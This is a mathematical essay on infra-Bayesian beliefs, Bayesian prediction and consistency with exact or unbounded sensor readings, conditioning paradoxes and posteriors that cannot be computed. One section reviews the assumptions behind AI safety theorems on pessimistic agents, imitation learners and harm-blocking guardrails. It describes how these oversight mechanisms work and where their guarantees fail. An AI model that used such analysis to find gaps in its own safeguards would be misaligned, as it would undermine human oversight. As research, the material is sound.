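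Continuity in the strict topology combines two requirements. Continuity from above ensures that some set of pairs produces the functional. Continuity from below, the same condition for increasing functions, ensures that for any bound on the constants, the measures in the pairs that matter lie in a compact set. Complete ignorance about the counter satisfies only the requirement from above. The set of all distributions over the readings produces its worst-case value, inf f(n). Continuity from below fails because the functions gₙ, equal to 1 up to n and 0 afterwards, increase to the constant 1, but each has the worst-case value 0.

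| Worst-case value of f on the pulse counter | Does a set of pairs produce it? | Compact almost-support? |
|---|---|---|
| expected value under one distribution | yes | yes |
| inf (f(n) + n) | yes | only in the corrected form |
| inf f(n) | yes | no |
| liminf f(n) | no | no |

Complete ignorance is therefore not an infradistribution on the pulse counter, although it is one on [0,1], which is compact. On the counter, it also has no literal worst case. If f(n) = 1/(n + 1), the lower bound on the expected value of f is 0, but no distribution attains it.

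When rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the theorem about continuity from above still holds, and strict continuity is still equivalent to having a set of pairs together with continuity from below. But compact almost-support is no longer equivalent to the other conditions. With unrestricted rewards, the beliefs over a Polish space (without the requirement that ψ(0) = 0 and ψ(1) = 1) themselves form a Polish space, so one can define beliefs about beliefs. The developer could prove this for rewards in [0,1] only under an additional assumption.

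### Updating without changing plans

The constants in the pairs let an agent update its beliefs without abandoning a good plan. Suppose the robot's alarm either sounds or stays silent, and its credal set contains two distributions, P and Q, and their mixtures. Under P the alarm sounds with probability 0.2, always because of an obstacle. Under Q it sounds with probability 0.8, always with a clear path. If the alarm stays silent, the robot earns 1. After an alarm, braking earns 0.5, and driving earns 1 if the path is clear and 0 if there is an obstacle.

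Before hearing anything, the robot can compare two plans for what to do after an alarm. Driving earns 0.8 under P and 1 under Q, so it guarantees 0.8. Braking earns 0.9 under P and 0.6 under Q, so it guarantees 0.6. The robot should plan to drive. But if the alarm sounds and the robot conditions P and Q on it separately, P makes an obstacle certain and Q makes a clear path certain. Driving now guarantees 0 and braking guarantees 0.5, so the robot brakes even though it planned to drive.

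The infra-Bayesian rule keeps the weights on the outcomes that remain possible and turns the expected reward from the excluded outcomes into a constant. P becomes a weight of 0.2 on an obstacle and a constant of 0.8, and Q becomes a weight of 0.8 on a clear path and a constant of 0.2. To normalize the result, the robot subtracts 0.2 from both constants and divides everything by 0.8. P then has a weight of 0.25 and a constant of 0.75, and Q has a weight of 1 and a constant of 0. Driving now has a worst-case value of 0.75 and braking has one of 0.5, so the robot keeps to its plan. P matters less than before because a robot in a world like P would most likely have heard nothing and earned 1.

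In general, let L be the function that is 1 where the observed event occurs and 0 elsewhere, called the indicator of the event, and let g be the reward for outcomes outside the event. The updated functional is

ψ′(f) = [ψ(Lf + (1 − L)g) − ψ((1 − L)g)] / [ψ(L + (1 − L)g) − ψ((1 − L)g)].

If the belief is a single distribution, g cancels and the formula gives the ordinary conditional expectation. With several distributions, the result depends on the choice of g. If silence had been worth 0 in the example, braking would have been the better plan from the start and would have remained so under the updated belief.

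The denominator takes the place of the event's probability. When the robot has a prior over several infradistributions, an update multiplies the weight of each one by its denominator, just as Bayes' rule multiplies by a likelihood. If a hypothesis has a denominator of zero, then in the worst case nothing after the observation can affect the reward. The update removes that hypothesis from the prior, and is undefined if every hypothesis has a denominator of zero.

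### Observing exactly 0.3

The formula evaluates ψ at Lf + (1 − L)g, and the duality theorem covers only continuous functions. This is no restriction when there are finitely many actions and observations, because the indicator of the event is then continuous. Any history close enough to one that begins "forward, contact" also begins that way. The pulse counter causes no difficulty either, because its readings are isolated from one another.

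On [0,1], the indicator of "the distance is exactly 0.3" is discontinuous, because it is 1 at 0.3 and 0 at every other point. The indicator of a bin, such as "the distance is between 0.295 and 0.305", is also discontinuous, because it jumps at the ends of the bin. By the intermediate value theorem, only the whole interval and the empty set have continuous indicators.

The theory handles this by letting L take values between 0 and 1, where L(x) is the probability that the sensor produces the observed reading if the true distance is x. Suppose that the display shows "0.30" with certainty at a distance of exactly 0.3, and that this probability falls linearly to zero at 0.29 and 0.31. To justify the update, one adds to each outcome a marker that records whether the display shows "0.30". The marker has only two values, so the event that the display shows "0.30" has a continuous indicator in the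 enlarged space. Updating on this event gives the formula above with the new L.

A robot whose hypotheses concern only the numbers on its display has a finite space and doesn't need this, but one that reasons about the true distance does, even if its sensor is digital. L is discontinuous if the sensor's bins are perfectly sharp. But if noise with a probability density enters before the rounding, L is continuous, because a small change in the true distance only slightly changes the chance of each displayed number. The continuity requirement therefore excludes idealized digital sensors more than real ones.

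Such an update also leads from a compact space to one that is not compact. In the example, the likelihood L is positive on the open interval between 0.29 and 0.31, which is not compact because it lacks its endpoints. The first version of the theory added the endpoints back. The 2020 version can leave them out, because an open subset of a Polish space is also Polish. It can therefore handle functions that are badly behaved at the points where the likelihood is zero.

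Making L narrower approximates an exact reading, but the denominator may shrink to zero, as it does in ordinary conditioning on events of probability zero. Ordinary probability theory handles this with the disintegration theorem, which splits a joint distribution into a distribution over readings and a conditional distribution for each reading. Infradistributions don't always split in this way. In the alarm example, the set includes a distribution with an alarm probability of 0.8 and another in which an obstacle is certain after an alarm. A set built by choosing the alarm probability and the conditional distributions separately would also contain the distribution that combines these two properties, which is not a mixture of P and Q. The alarm has only two readings, so continuity doesn't cause this failure. The developers have shown that every credal set has a standard nearby set that does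 split.

One could instead let ψ evaluate all bounded measurable functions, including the indicator of every bin and every single point. The set of pairs would then have to contain finitely additive measures, whose weights must add up over finitely many disjoint sets but, unlike those of ordinary measures, need not add up over countably many. These measures come from the linear functionals that define the hyperplanes. A linear functional that is continuous with respect to the largest difference between functions gives each set a weight, which is the functional's value on the set's indicator. By linearity, these weights add up over finitely many disjoint sets. For infinitely many sets, the partial sums of the indicators need not converge uniformly, so the weights need not add up. For example, some finitely additive measures on the pulse counter's readings give every single reading weight 0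 and the whole set weight 1, and the limit inferior is a worst case over measures of this kind.

The pulse counter's problem would also arise on [0,1] if beliefs had to evaluate measurable functions. One example is the functional that takes f to its limit inferior along the distances 0.3 + 1/n. For continuous f this is f(0.3), which corresponds to certainty that the distance is 0.3. If f may be any measurable function, the functional gives the event "exactly 0.3" the value 0 and every open interval that starts at 0.3 the value 1, which no ordinary measure does. Compactness therefore prevents the problem on [0,1] only when beliefs are defined on continuous functions. The developers thought that a version with measurable functions could probably work, but avoided it because most textbook results assume countable additivity.

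### Conjunction in infra-Bayesian logic

Infra-Bayesian logic is an attempt to write hypotheses as sentences, so that an agent can give simpler hypotheses more weight. It would provide an infra-Bayesian counterpart to AIXI, a theoretical agent that weights computable environments by the length of their shortest description. A predicate in this logic is a closed convex set of measures, each with total weight at most 1. If a measure is in the set, so is every smaller measure. "Or" is the closed convex hull of the union of two sets, and "and" is their intersection.

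On [0,1], conjunction is not continuous. The predicates "the distance is exactly ½ − 1/n" and "the distance is exactly ½ + 1/n" contradict each other for every n, so their intersection contains only the zero measure. As n grows, both converge to "the distance is exactly ½", and the conjunction of that predicate with itself is the same predicate, which is consistent. The quantifier "for all" has a similar discontinuity, as does the step that turns a predicate about readings into one about the underlying states. For example, if a sensor shows 0 for everything behind the robot, the reading 1/n is compatible with only one position, but the reading 0 is compatible with every position behind the robot.

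Limiting the range of readings does not help, since [0,1] is already compact. Rounding readings to finitely many values does make conjunction continuous. On a finite set, if a measure lies in both limiting sets, each approximating set contains a measure close to it. Taking the smaller of these two measures' weights at each reading gives a measure that is still close and belongs to both approximating sets. But this continuity is not uniform in the resolution. Suppose two predicates are both "the reading is in this bin", and one is moved to the neighbouring bin, a distance δ away. If the distance between measures reflects the distance between readings, that predicate changes by δ and the conjunction changes by 1. Conjunction can therefore amplify a change by a factor of at least 1/δ, which is 256 for 256 bins on a unit range and 65,536 for a 16-bit sensor.

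Researchers developing the logic tried several repairs. One was to allow discontinuous maps, but then translating in two steps no longer gives the same result as translating in one. Another was to blur the predicates, so that a predicate that allows one reading must also allow nearby readings with less weight. Conjunction then becomes continuous, but it can still enlarge distances by a factor of at least 3/2, and such factors multiply when a sentence combines many operations. They found no interpretation that works for the full, higher-order logic, in which predicates can apply to other predicates.

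A weaker, first-order logic over finite sets works and covers all the paper's examples, which seems to support the finite-precision side. But a finite sensor avoids the problem only for sentences about readings. The problem remains for sentences about beliefs, because the beliefs over just two readings already form a continuum.

### Beliefs about unbounded quantities

The problem with the limit inferior arises on an infinite discrete set, so limiting the range of the observations removes it, but rounding them does not. On the 256 readings of an 8-bit sensor, as on [0,1], every functional with the four properties comes from a set of measures.

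One can reasonably call this a technicality. The belief is that the count will exceed every number, which no count does. If the engineer makes the space compact by adding the reading "no echo", the limit inferior of any function continuous on the enlarged space is its value at "no echo", so the strange belief becomes ordinary certainty that the reading will be "no echo".

Complete ignorance is harder to dismiss, because a cautious designer might well want a robot to start with it. Suppose the robot earns 1 at every count, but looks up its rewards in a table that stops at n and returns 0 for larger counts. As the table gets longer, the worst-case value approaches 1 under a belief with compact almost-support, but stays at 0 under complete ignorance. To avoid this, the designer has to limit the tails of all the distributions in the set at once. An upper limit of 100 on the expected count is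 enough, since the probability of a count above 10,000 is then less than 1%, and a table up to 10,000 gives a worst-case value of at least 0.99.

If the count has a maximum, complete ignorance becomes an acceptable infradistribution, but the guarantee stays at 0 until the table covers every possible count. That takes 256 entries for an 8-bit counter and about 4.3 billion for a 32-bit counter. With the limit on the expected count, the same 10,001 entries give the same guarantee whatever the maximum is.

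## Bayesian prediction with infinitely many possible observations

A Bayesian robot predicts each reading with a mixture, which is the average of its hypotheses' forecasts weighted by their current probabilities. If the true environment has prior weight w, the mixture's total expected prediction error is at most ln(1/w), however many values a reading can take. The size of the hypothesis class matters more than the size of the observation space, because a prior cannot give positive weight to every member of an uncountable class.

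### The dominance bound

The error in this bound is relative entropy, which is the average of the logarithm of the ratio of true probability to forecast probability, weighted by the true probabilities. It is zero for a perfect forecast. If the true chance that the bumper reports contact is ½ and the forecast is ¼, the relative entropy is ½ ln 2 + ½ ln ⅔, or about 0.14.

Let μ(x₁…xₙ) be the true probability of the first n readings and ξ(x₁…xₙ) the mixture's probability. The mixture is a weighted sum over all hypotheses, and one term of the sum is w μ(x₁…xₙ), so

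ξ(x₁…xₙ) ≥ w μ(x₁…xₙ).

Theorists say that the mixture dominates the truth. It follows that ln(μ/ξ) is at most ln(1/w) for every sequence of readings. By the chain rule, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its readings, each conditional on the earlier ones. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and averaging over sequences gives

E[D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ] = E ln[μ(x₁…xₙ)/ξ(x₁…xₙ)] ≤ ln(1/w),

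where Dₜ is the relative entropy of the forecast for reading t. The right-hand side does not contain n, so the bound covers an infinite lifetime.

Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* states the bound for finitely many possible readings, and *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* contains the same calculation line by line. The argument also works for exact readings. A single exact sequence may have probability zero, but the mixture ξ and the truth μ still satisfy ξ(A) ≥ w μ(A) for every measurable set A of sequences. The truth therefore has a density of at most 1/w relative to the mixture. The rest of the proof is the same, with integrals in place of sums.

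Suppose the true environment has weight 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. The robot's total expected error is then at most 20 ln 2, or about 13.9. A forecast that is wrong by more than 0.1 about the probability of some event has a relative entropy of at least 0.02, so the expected number of such forecasts is at most 693. This bound is the same at any sensor resolution, whether 8-bit, 32-bit or exact, because rounding cannot increase relative entropy.

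When the robot also chooses actions, the bound covers only its forecasts for the actions it actually takes, so a robot that never drives towards the staircase can stay wrong about the staircase forever.

Hutter also covers the case where the true environment is outside the class. If the class contains a model with weight w whose total relative entropy from the truth is at most c, the bound becomes ln(1/w) + c. This condition can be hard to meet when readings are exact. If the true reading is always 0.301 and the model predicts exactly 0.300, for example, the relative entropy is infinite. Noise with a probability density makes it finite, but very precise readings can still make a posterior sensitive to small errors in the models.

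### When the truth has weight zero

Suppose a distance sensor has normally distributed noise and an unknown constant bias of up to a centimetre in either direction. There are uncountably many possible biases, and a uniform prior gives each of them weight zero. Since ln(1/0) is infinite, the dominance bound provides no guarantee.

One can use the prior weight near the truth instead. Let B be a set of hypotheses with total weight w(B), each with a relative entropy from the truth of at most ε per reading. The mixture is at least w(B) times the average of the hypotheses in B, so its total expected error over n readings is at most

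ln(1/w(B)) + nε.

A smaller set B reduces the second term but increases the first.

If the hypotheses depend smoothly on d parameters, relative entropy near the truth grows with the square of the distance between parameters. With ε = 1/n, the set B therefore extends about 1/√n in each direction, and its weight is roughly a constant times n^(−d/2). The error bound is then (d/2) ln n plus a constant. Hutter's intuition is that the robot has to estimate the parameters to within about 1/√n. For two parameters and a million readings, (d/2) ln n is 13.8, almost the same as the bound for one hypothesis with weight 2⁻²⁰. The total error can keep growing, but the average error per reading goes to zero.

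The number of parameters may depend on the sensor's resolution. If the robot learns a separate probability for each bin, its model has 255 free parameters with an 8-bit sensor and 65,535 with a 16-bit sensor. The number of readings it needs for a small average error grows roughly in proportion to the number of bins, so no single number of readings guarantees such an error at every resolution. A prior that favours smooth densities can avoid this problem, because a reading in one bin is then also evidence about neighbouring bins.

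A well-chosen prior can help even if the class is uncountable and has no smooth parameters. In *Finite-time optimality of Bayesian predictors*, Ryabko (2018) proves a result for any set of environments and any predictor, provided there are finitely many possible readings. Some prior on a countable part of the set gives a mixture whose total error exceeds the predictor's by at most 8 log n plus a smaller term, in every environment of the set. The smaller term is proportional to the logarithm of the number of possible readings, so it grows with the sensor's number of bits and becomes infinite for exact readings. There is no general method for finding such a prior.

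### Freedman's results

These bounds concern forecasts. A related question is whether the posterior eventually concentrates around the true hypothesis, a property that statisticians call consistency.

Suppose the readings are independent and can take only finitely many values, so that a hypothesis is a list of probabilities. A hypothesis is in the support of a prior if every neighbourhood of it has positive prior weight. The statistician David Freedman proved in 1963 that the posterior concentrates around the truth whenever the truth is in the support. With finitely many values, hypotheses whose probabilities are close enough to the true ones also have a small relative entropy from the truth. The set B from the previous bound therefore has positive weight whenever the truth is in the support.

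This step fails for the pulse counter. Two distributions can be almost equal even though one excludes counts the other allows, which makes the relative entropy infinite. A prior can give positive weight to every neighbourhood of the truth while putting all of that weight on hypotheses that exclude counts the truth allows.

For example, suppose the true distribution P gives a count of m or more probability 1/√(m + 1) at each step. The robot gives prior weight ½ to a wrong hypothesis Q, an equal mixture of P and certainty that the count is zero. It divides the other half among P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on, giving Pₖ weight 2^−(k+2), where Pₖ is P conditioned on the count being at most k. These hypotheses converge to P, so P is in the prior's support.

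A single count above k rules out Pₖ. Large counts are so common that, once n is large, the highest of the first n counts is almost surely above 2n. The hypotheses Pₖ that survive then have a combined prior weight below 2^(−2n). They give the readings a higher probability than P does, but by a factor of at most about e^√n. Q gives the readings at least 2^(−n) times the probability that P gives them. The posterior therefore converges to Q, and the robot ends up certain that the chance of a zero is 0.65 when it is 0.29.

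If the counter has a maximum K, and P is cut off there, the truth is one of the robot's hypotheses, so the dominance bound applies and the total error is at most about K ln 2. But the failure becomes a long delay, because the robot prefers Q until it has seen about 2.7K readings. That is roughly 700 readings for an 8-bit counter and 11.5 billion for a 32-bit counter, which would take 36 years at ten readings a second.

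Confining the readings to a compact set does not restore consistency. If the sensor displays 1/(m + 1) instead of m, all the readings lie in [0,1] and the posterior still converges to Q. Rounding the display to a resolution δ restores consistency, but the delay grows in proportion to 1/δ.

Freedman showed in 1965 that when there are countably many possible readings, failures of this kind are topologically typical among pairs of a prior and a true distribution. A property is topologically typical if the set of pairs that have it is comeager, meaning that it contains the intersection of countably many open dense sets. A set of pairs is dense if an arbitrarily small change can move any pair into it, and open if a small enough change never moves a pair out of it.

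A comeager set can still have probability zero. Suppose we list the rational numbers between 0 and 1 and centre an interval of length ε/2ⁱ on the ith one. The union of these intervals is open and dense, but its total length is at most ε. The intersection of the unions for ε = 1, ½, ⅓ and so on is comeager and has length zero, so its probability under the uniform distribution is zero.

Defenders of Bayesian methods can reply with a theorem Joseph Doob published in 1949. It shows that, under mild conditions, a prior gives total probability zero to the truths for which it fails. The example with Q fits this theorem, since the robot's prior gives P probability zero. The reply is convincing if the prior describes how the world was really chosen, but weaker if the prior is only a designer's guess, because the zero probability of failure then comes from the same guess.

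The posterior can fail to find the truth even when a computer can calculate both the prior and the truth to any accuracy. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Schnorr randomness and Effective Bayesian Consistency and Inconsistency*, prove that there is such a failing pair near any pair of a prior and a truth. They also prove a computable version of Doob's theorem, in which the posterior finds every truth that is Schnorr random with respect to the prior. Such a truth passes every computable test, of a certain kind, for belonging to a set of prior probability zero. They work with sequences of whole numbers, so the failures don't require a continuum of readings, and they quote Persi Diaconis and Freedman's 1986 remark that "all the paradoxes of inconsistency already appear" in this setting.

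### What three safety theorems assume

Several alignment results avoid Freedman's problem by assuming that the truth belongs to a countable class and has positive prior weight. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, study an agent that plans for the worst plausible environment. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, study an agent that imitates a human demonstrator. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study a guardrail that blocks actions that are dangerous according to some plausible theory.

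| Theorem | Observations | Members of the countable class | What weakens the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | finite | environments, mentor policies | low prior weight |
| Cohen and colleagues | no stated restriction | demonstrator policies | low prior weight, many actions |
| Bengio and colleagues | any Polish space if independent, otherwise any Radon space | theories of the data | low prior weight |

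The pessimistic agent keeps just enough of its most probable environments to cover a fraction β of its posterior, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case total reward among them. It can also let a mentor choose the action. This design prevents a catastrophe E as long as the agent keeps an environment that is identical to the true one until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. No reading before E can distinguish the two environments, so the ratio of their posterior weights stays constant until then. Any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent prefers another action or asks the mentor.

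If the imagined environment has prior weight v, the probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most (1 − β)/v. For this bound to be at most 1% when v = 2⁻³⁰, 1 − β must be below about 10⁻¹¹. The proof uses the fact that the reciprocal of the true environment's posterior weight never increases in expectation. The probability that it ever grows by a factor of c is therefore at most 1/c for any observation space.

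Cohen and Hutter assume finitely many observations, which ensures that a best worst-case policy exists. For the safety argument, it is enough to have a measurable rule that picks any policy with a positive worst-case value whenever one exists. They also assume that a program can check within a time limit whether E has happened. This fails if E is the event that an exact reading equals 0.3, because no program can confirm that in finite time. They point out that one could instead assume directly that the class contains the imagined environment. With these two changes, the safety argument covers exact readings. Their separate proof that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor would need more work, because it relies on lemmas for finite alphabets.

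In the imitation theorem, observations are only the context in which the demonstrator acts. The imitator keeps a set of plausible demonstrator policies and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. It uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator. If q is the probability of asking at a given step, the expected sum of q³ over all steps is at most

|A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12),

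where |A| is the number of actions, w is the prior weight of the demonstrator's policy and α is a threshold for which policies count as plausible. The number of possible observations does not appear. The number of actions does, so the bound gets worse if a continuous steering angle is divided more finely.

The bound is also very loose. In a toy example by Cohen and colleagues with 17 actions, about half a million possible demonstrators and α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, while the formula gives about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The bound is so large here for reasons unrelated to the sensor.

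Bengio and colleagues allow continuous observations. The observation space can be any Polish space when the data are independent, and any Radon space when they are not. On a Radon space, every probability distribution has almost all its probability on some compact set. Their guardrail ranks theories by posterior weight and keeps each theory whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all higher-ranked theories. It rejects an action if any of these theories gives too high a probability of harm. If α is less than δw, where w is the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the true probability of harm. For w = 2⁻²⁰ and δ = 1%, this guarantee requires α to be below about 10⁻⁸.

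They tested the guardrail on an agent choosing among ten actions with normally distributed rewards, so an observed reward could be any real number. The guardrail had to consider only 1,024 possible reward vectors. It rejected almost every action when α was close to 0 and let the agent cause frequent explosions when α was close to 1. The theorem still applied with a continuum of rewards, but the caution it requires left the agent with few permitted actions.

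Bengio and colleagues also explain why their convergence proof for independent data needs a countable class. Doob's theorem does not cover a set of theories whose total prior probability is zero, and a theory with positive prior probability cannot be in that set. In an uncountable class, the true theory may have prior probability zero and be in the set, for which they cite Freedman.

Cohen and Hutter argue that a countable class can contain every environment that a computer can simulate, in a suitable sense. A sensor whose bias is an arbitrary real number may fall outside that class, but computable models can approximate it. With such approximations, the forecasting error again grows like ln n. Approximation is not enough for the safety theorems, which require the true environment, policy or theory itself to have positive weight.

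### Forecasting with incomplete models

A forecaster also doesn't need a complete model of the truth. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) lets each hypothesis be a convex set of distributions over infinite sequences of observations, much like a credal set. For example, suppose a sensor has three possible readings and returns one of them uniformly at random 30% of the time. The incomplete model that gives each reading a probability of at least 0.1 is then correct, however complicated the rest of the world is.

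Kosoy proves that, for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a single forecaster whose forecasts almost surely converge to every model on the list that the true distribution satisfies. The observation space at each step can be any compact Polish space, so the theorem already covers exact readings in [0,1].

The proof treats the forecast as the prices in a betting market. Each model has gamblers who profit if the model is true and the forecast violates it. The forecaster sets prices at which the gamblers together cannot make a net profit, whatever happens next. This limits each gambler's total profit, so the forecast cannot keep violating a true model.

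Compactness ensures that such prices exist. If the observation space is compact, so is the space of distributions over infinite sequences, and the Kakutani–Glicksberg–Fan fixed-point theorem then provides the prices, as long as the bets change continuously with them. On the pulse counter, the forecaster can face a gambler that no prices defeat. For a forecast ν of the next count, let the gambler's bet pay

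max(0, 1 − 100 ν(x or more))

if the count is x. The bet pays only for counts in the top 1% of the forecast, so its fair price is below 0.01. But for large enough x it pays almost 1. Whatever the forecast, some count gives the gambler a profit of more than 0.9. This blocks the proof on the pulse counter, but it does not refute the theorem there, because the theorem needs only the gamblers associated with the listed models.

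The guarantee for exact readings is weaker than the dominance bound in two ways. It gives no rate of convergence, and it measures the distance between forecasts by how much they differ in the expected values of functions that change slowly with the readings. If the true reading is certain to be 0.301, a forecast of exactly 0.300 is almost right by this measure, although the relative entropy of the truth with respect to the forecast is infinite.

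Conditioning is also less definite. With finitely many possible readings, the forecaster can condition each distribution in a model on the history so far. With infinitely many, an exact history may have probability zero, so Kosoy uses a set that contains the conditional distributions for almost every history and changes with the history in a suitably closed way. This set can be larger than necessary, and if it contains every distribution consistent with the history, the theorem holds trivially.

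The theorem does apply to the pulse counter once "no echo" is added as a reading, but very large counts are then close to "no echo" and to one another. A forecast that confuses a count of a million with a count of a billion can therefore be almost right by the theorem's measure.

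## Updating on very precise readings

Bayes' rule updates on an event by dividing by the event's prior probability. A robot with an exact sensor observes events of probability zero, so the rule gives zero divided by zero. One could condition on narrower and narrower events around the observed one and take the limit, but *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms* (2026) warns that different heuristic arguments lead to different values. This happens even when every step uses a sensor of finite precision.

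### Two sensors that report "equal"

Two posts stand at distances X and Y from the robot. The robot treats these distances as independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 metre. A sensor then reports that they are equal.

If the sensor compares the arrival times of two echoes, it measures the difference Y − X. Suppose it reports "equal" when the difference is at most 1 cm in either direction. For a given x, Y then has to fall in a range 2 cm wide, which has probability 0.02 unless x is within 1 cm of either end of the scale. Because this probability is the same for almost every x, the report gives almost no information about X. As the tolerance shrinks, the posterior for X approaches the uniform distribution, with mean ½ and P(X > ½) = ½.

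A sensor that compares the strengths of the echoes measures the ratio Y/X instead. Suppose it reports "equal" when the ratio is within 1% of 1. At x = 0.1 m, Y has to fall in a range 2 mm wide, and at x = 0.9 m in a range 18 mm wide. Given X = x, the chance of the report is 0.02x, so Bayes' rule weights the uniform density in proportion to x. As the tolerance shrinks to zero, the posterior density approaches 2x, which has mean ⅔ and gives P(X > ½) = ¾. With a tolerance of 1%, this probability is already 0.749.

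Suppose that driving earns 1 if the first post is more than half a metre away and 0 otherwise, while braking always earns 0.6. After the report "equal", the robot should brake if its sensor measures differences and drive if its sensor measures ratios. This disagreement remains however many bits of precision the sensors have, even though both events shrink to the same event, X = Y. More generally, if the tolerance at distance x is proportional to w(x), so is the limiting density. Bungert and Wacker (2020) note in *The lion in the attic* that conditioning on such an event can produce almost any probability distribution.

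Mathematicians call this the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. According to *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018), Émile Borel demanded a realistic description of the measurement that divides the possibilities into events of positive probability. Andrey Kolmogorov answered more formally that one may not condition on an isolated event of probability zero. The disintegration theorem lets one condition on a whole variable, such as Y − X or Y/X, but it determines the posterior only for almost every value of that variable. Determining the posterior at a single reading requires a further assumption, such as continuity.

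Borel's demand is an early form of the finite-precision argument, and it works here. Once the designer has described the bins, the robot has exactly one correct posterior. But giving a number of bits does not describe the bins, and a model that contains only the statement "X = Y" does not determine the posterior.

*A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (Trésor and Lukashchuk, 2025) proposes that the modeller specify a distance between outcomes along with the prior. The posterior is then the limit of distributions that give less weight to outcomes further from the observed event. This makes the posterior unique, but the modeller still has to choose the distance.

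They tested the choice in a simulation of a robot that tracks an object's orientation. One instrument measured the object's compass direction to within a narrow tolerance, and a second, noisier sensor measured the whole orientation. In one version, the first instrument's error was an angle in space, as with a camera. In the other, it was a difference between readings on a dial, as with an encoder on a vertical axis. Two analysts, each assuming one of these geometries, computed 90% intervals for the object's pitch in 2,000 trials at each noise level. Only the analyst who assumed the instrument's actual geometry got intervals that contained the true pitch at the correct 90% rate. But the analysts agreed when the second sensor had little noise, because its reading then outweighed the difference between their assumptions.

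A mistake about the bins can also cause little loss on average. If the robot has a ratio sensor but treats "equal" as a report about the difference, it brakes and loses 0.15. With a tolerance of 1%, this report comes up in about one trial in a hundred, and the average loss from misreading this one report goes to zero as the sensor gets finer. The loss after the report stays at 0.15, so a guarantee that has to hold after every history can't depend on the report being rare.

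### Posteriors that no program can compute

Even when the correct posterior is unique, the robot still has to calculate it. *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2010) proves that no general program can do this for exact readings. The paper calls a distribution computable if a program with access to random bits can sample from it to any accuracy. It constructs a computable joint distribution of a reading and a hidden number, and shows that no program can compute the posterior for the hidden number given the reading.

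A machine picks a program from a list of all computer programs, numbered from 0, choosing program n with probability (4/5)(1/5)ⁿ. It runs the program and, at each step, prints one binary digit of a reading x between 0 and 1. The digit printed at the step where the program halts is 0 with probability ⅔. All other digits, before and after, are fair coin tosses. Sampling is easy because the machine only has to run the program for as many steps as it prints digits.

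Suppose the robot sees x exactly and tries to infer which program the machine picked. If program n never halts, the density of x given n is 1. If it halts, the density is 4/3 or ⅔, depending on the digit at that step. Bayes' rule multiplies this density by the prior probability of n and divides by the total density f(x). The base-5 expansion of 15f(x)/4 has the digit 3 for every program that never halts and the digit 2 or 4 for every program that does. Computing the posterior would therefore reveal which programs halt, and Alan Turing proved that no program can decide this in general. The posterior is not computable on any set of readings with total probability above 5/6. It is still not computable if the construction is smoothed so that the posterior changes continuously with the reading.

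Rounding helps because a robot that sees only the first b digits has to run each program for only b steps. Ackerman and colleagues prove more generally that conditioning is computable for discrete readings of positive probability. It is also computable if the sensor adds independent noise with a bounded, computable density, such as normally distributed noise.

This favours the finite-precision side, since real sensors round their readings, add noise or both. For a robot with such a sensor, the posterior given the rounded or noisy reading is the correct one, not an approximation. The other side can point out that no program can compute, in general, how many digits are enough for a given accuracy. For example, if program 0 halts at step one billion, its odds against a program that never halts change at the billionth digit, by a factor of 4/3 or 2/3. Nor can any program compute how little noise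 would bring the posterior within a given distance of the noise-free one. An engineer who adds artificial noise to make the calculation possible therefore has no general way to bound the resulting error.

Computability is also a weak property, because a program that computes a posterior may take far too long, even with finitely many values and no continuous readings. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, for instance, no fast program can sample from the possible inputs of a one-way function given its output.

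### Small errors in the model

A simpler result in the same work has wider consequences. Suppose the reading 0.3 has probability zero under some joint distribution of readings and hidden states. If we move a small share ε of the total probability to the exact reading 0.3, paired with any distribution we choose over the hidden states, no event's probability changes by more than ε. But if the robot then reads exactly 0.3, its posterior is the distribution we chose.

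A finite sensor has the same problem when its bins are less probable than ε. Suppose the hypotheses "obstacle" and "clear path" each start with probability ½, and the robot's reading has probability 1/2ᵇ under both, where b is the number of bits. Under each hypothesis, the designer may be wrong about the probability of any event by up to 0.001. The table shows which posterior probabilities of an obstacle are compatible with errors up to this size.

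| Bits | Probability of the reading | Possible posterior for "obstacle" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.49 to 0.51 |
| 8 | 0.0039 | 0.37 to 0.63 |
| 9 | 0.0020 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0 to 1 |

With 10 bits, an error of 0.001 is large enough to reduce the reading's probability to zero under one hypothesis. Each row describes a finite sensor, but no single guarantee against model errors holds at every resolution.

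Owhadi and colleagues prove that brittleness can arise in this way even if the statistician starts from a fully specified prior. The statistician has a family of distributions for a single reading, a prior over the family, and a quantity to estimate, such as the mean. The readings are independent and known to within δ. The main assumption is that as δ goes to zero, so does the highest probability that any distribution in the family gives to any interval of radius δ. Most standard models with continuous readings satisfy it.

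A perturbed prior replaces each distribution in the family with another less than ε away. The theorem covers two distances. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The Prokhorov distance also counts two distributions as close if moving probability over short distances can turn one into the other.

For every ε > 0 there is a resolution below which the perturbed priors' posterior estimates range at least from the lowest to the highest value that the original prior allows. This is true for any number of readings, whatever their values. Because δ stays above zero, every event in the theorem can have positive probability, and the ambiguity about X = Y does not affect the result.

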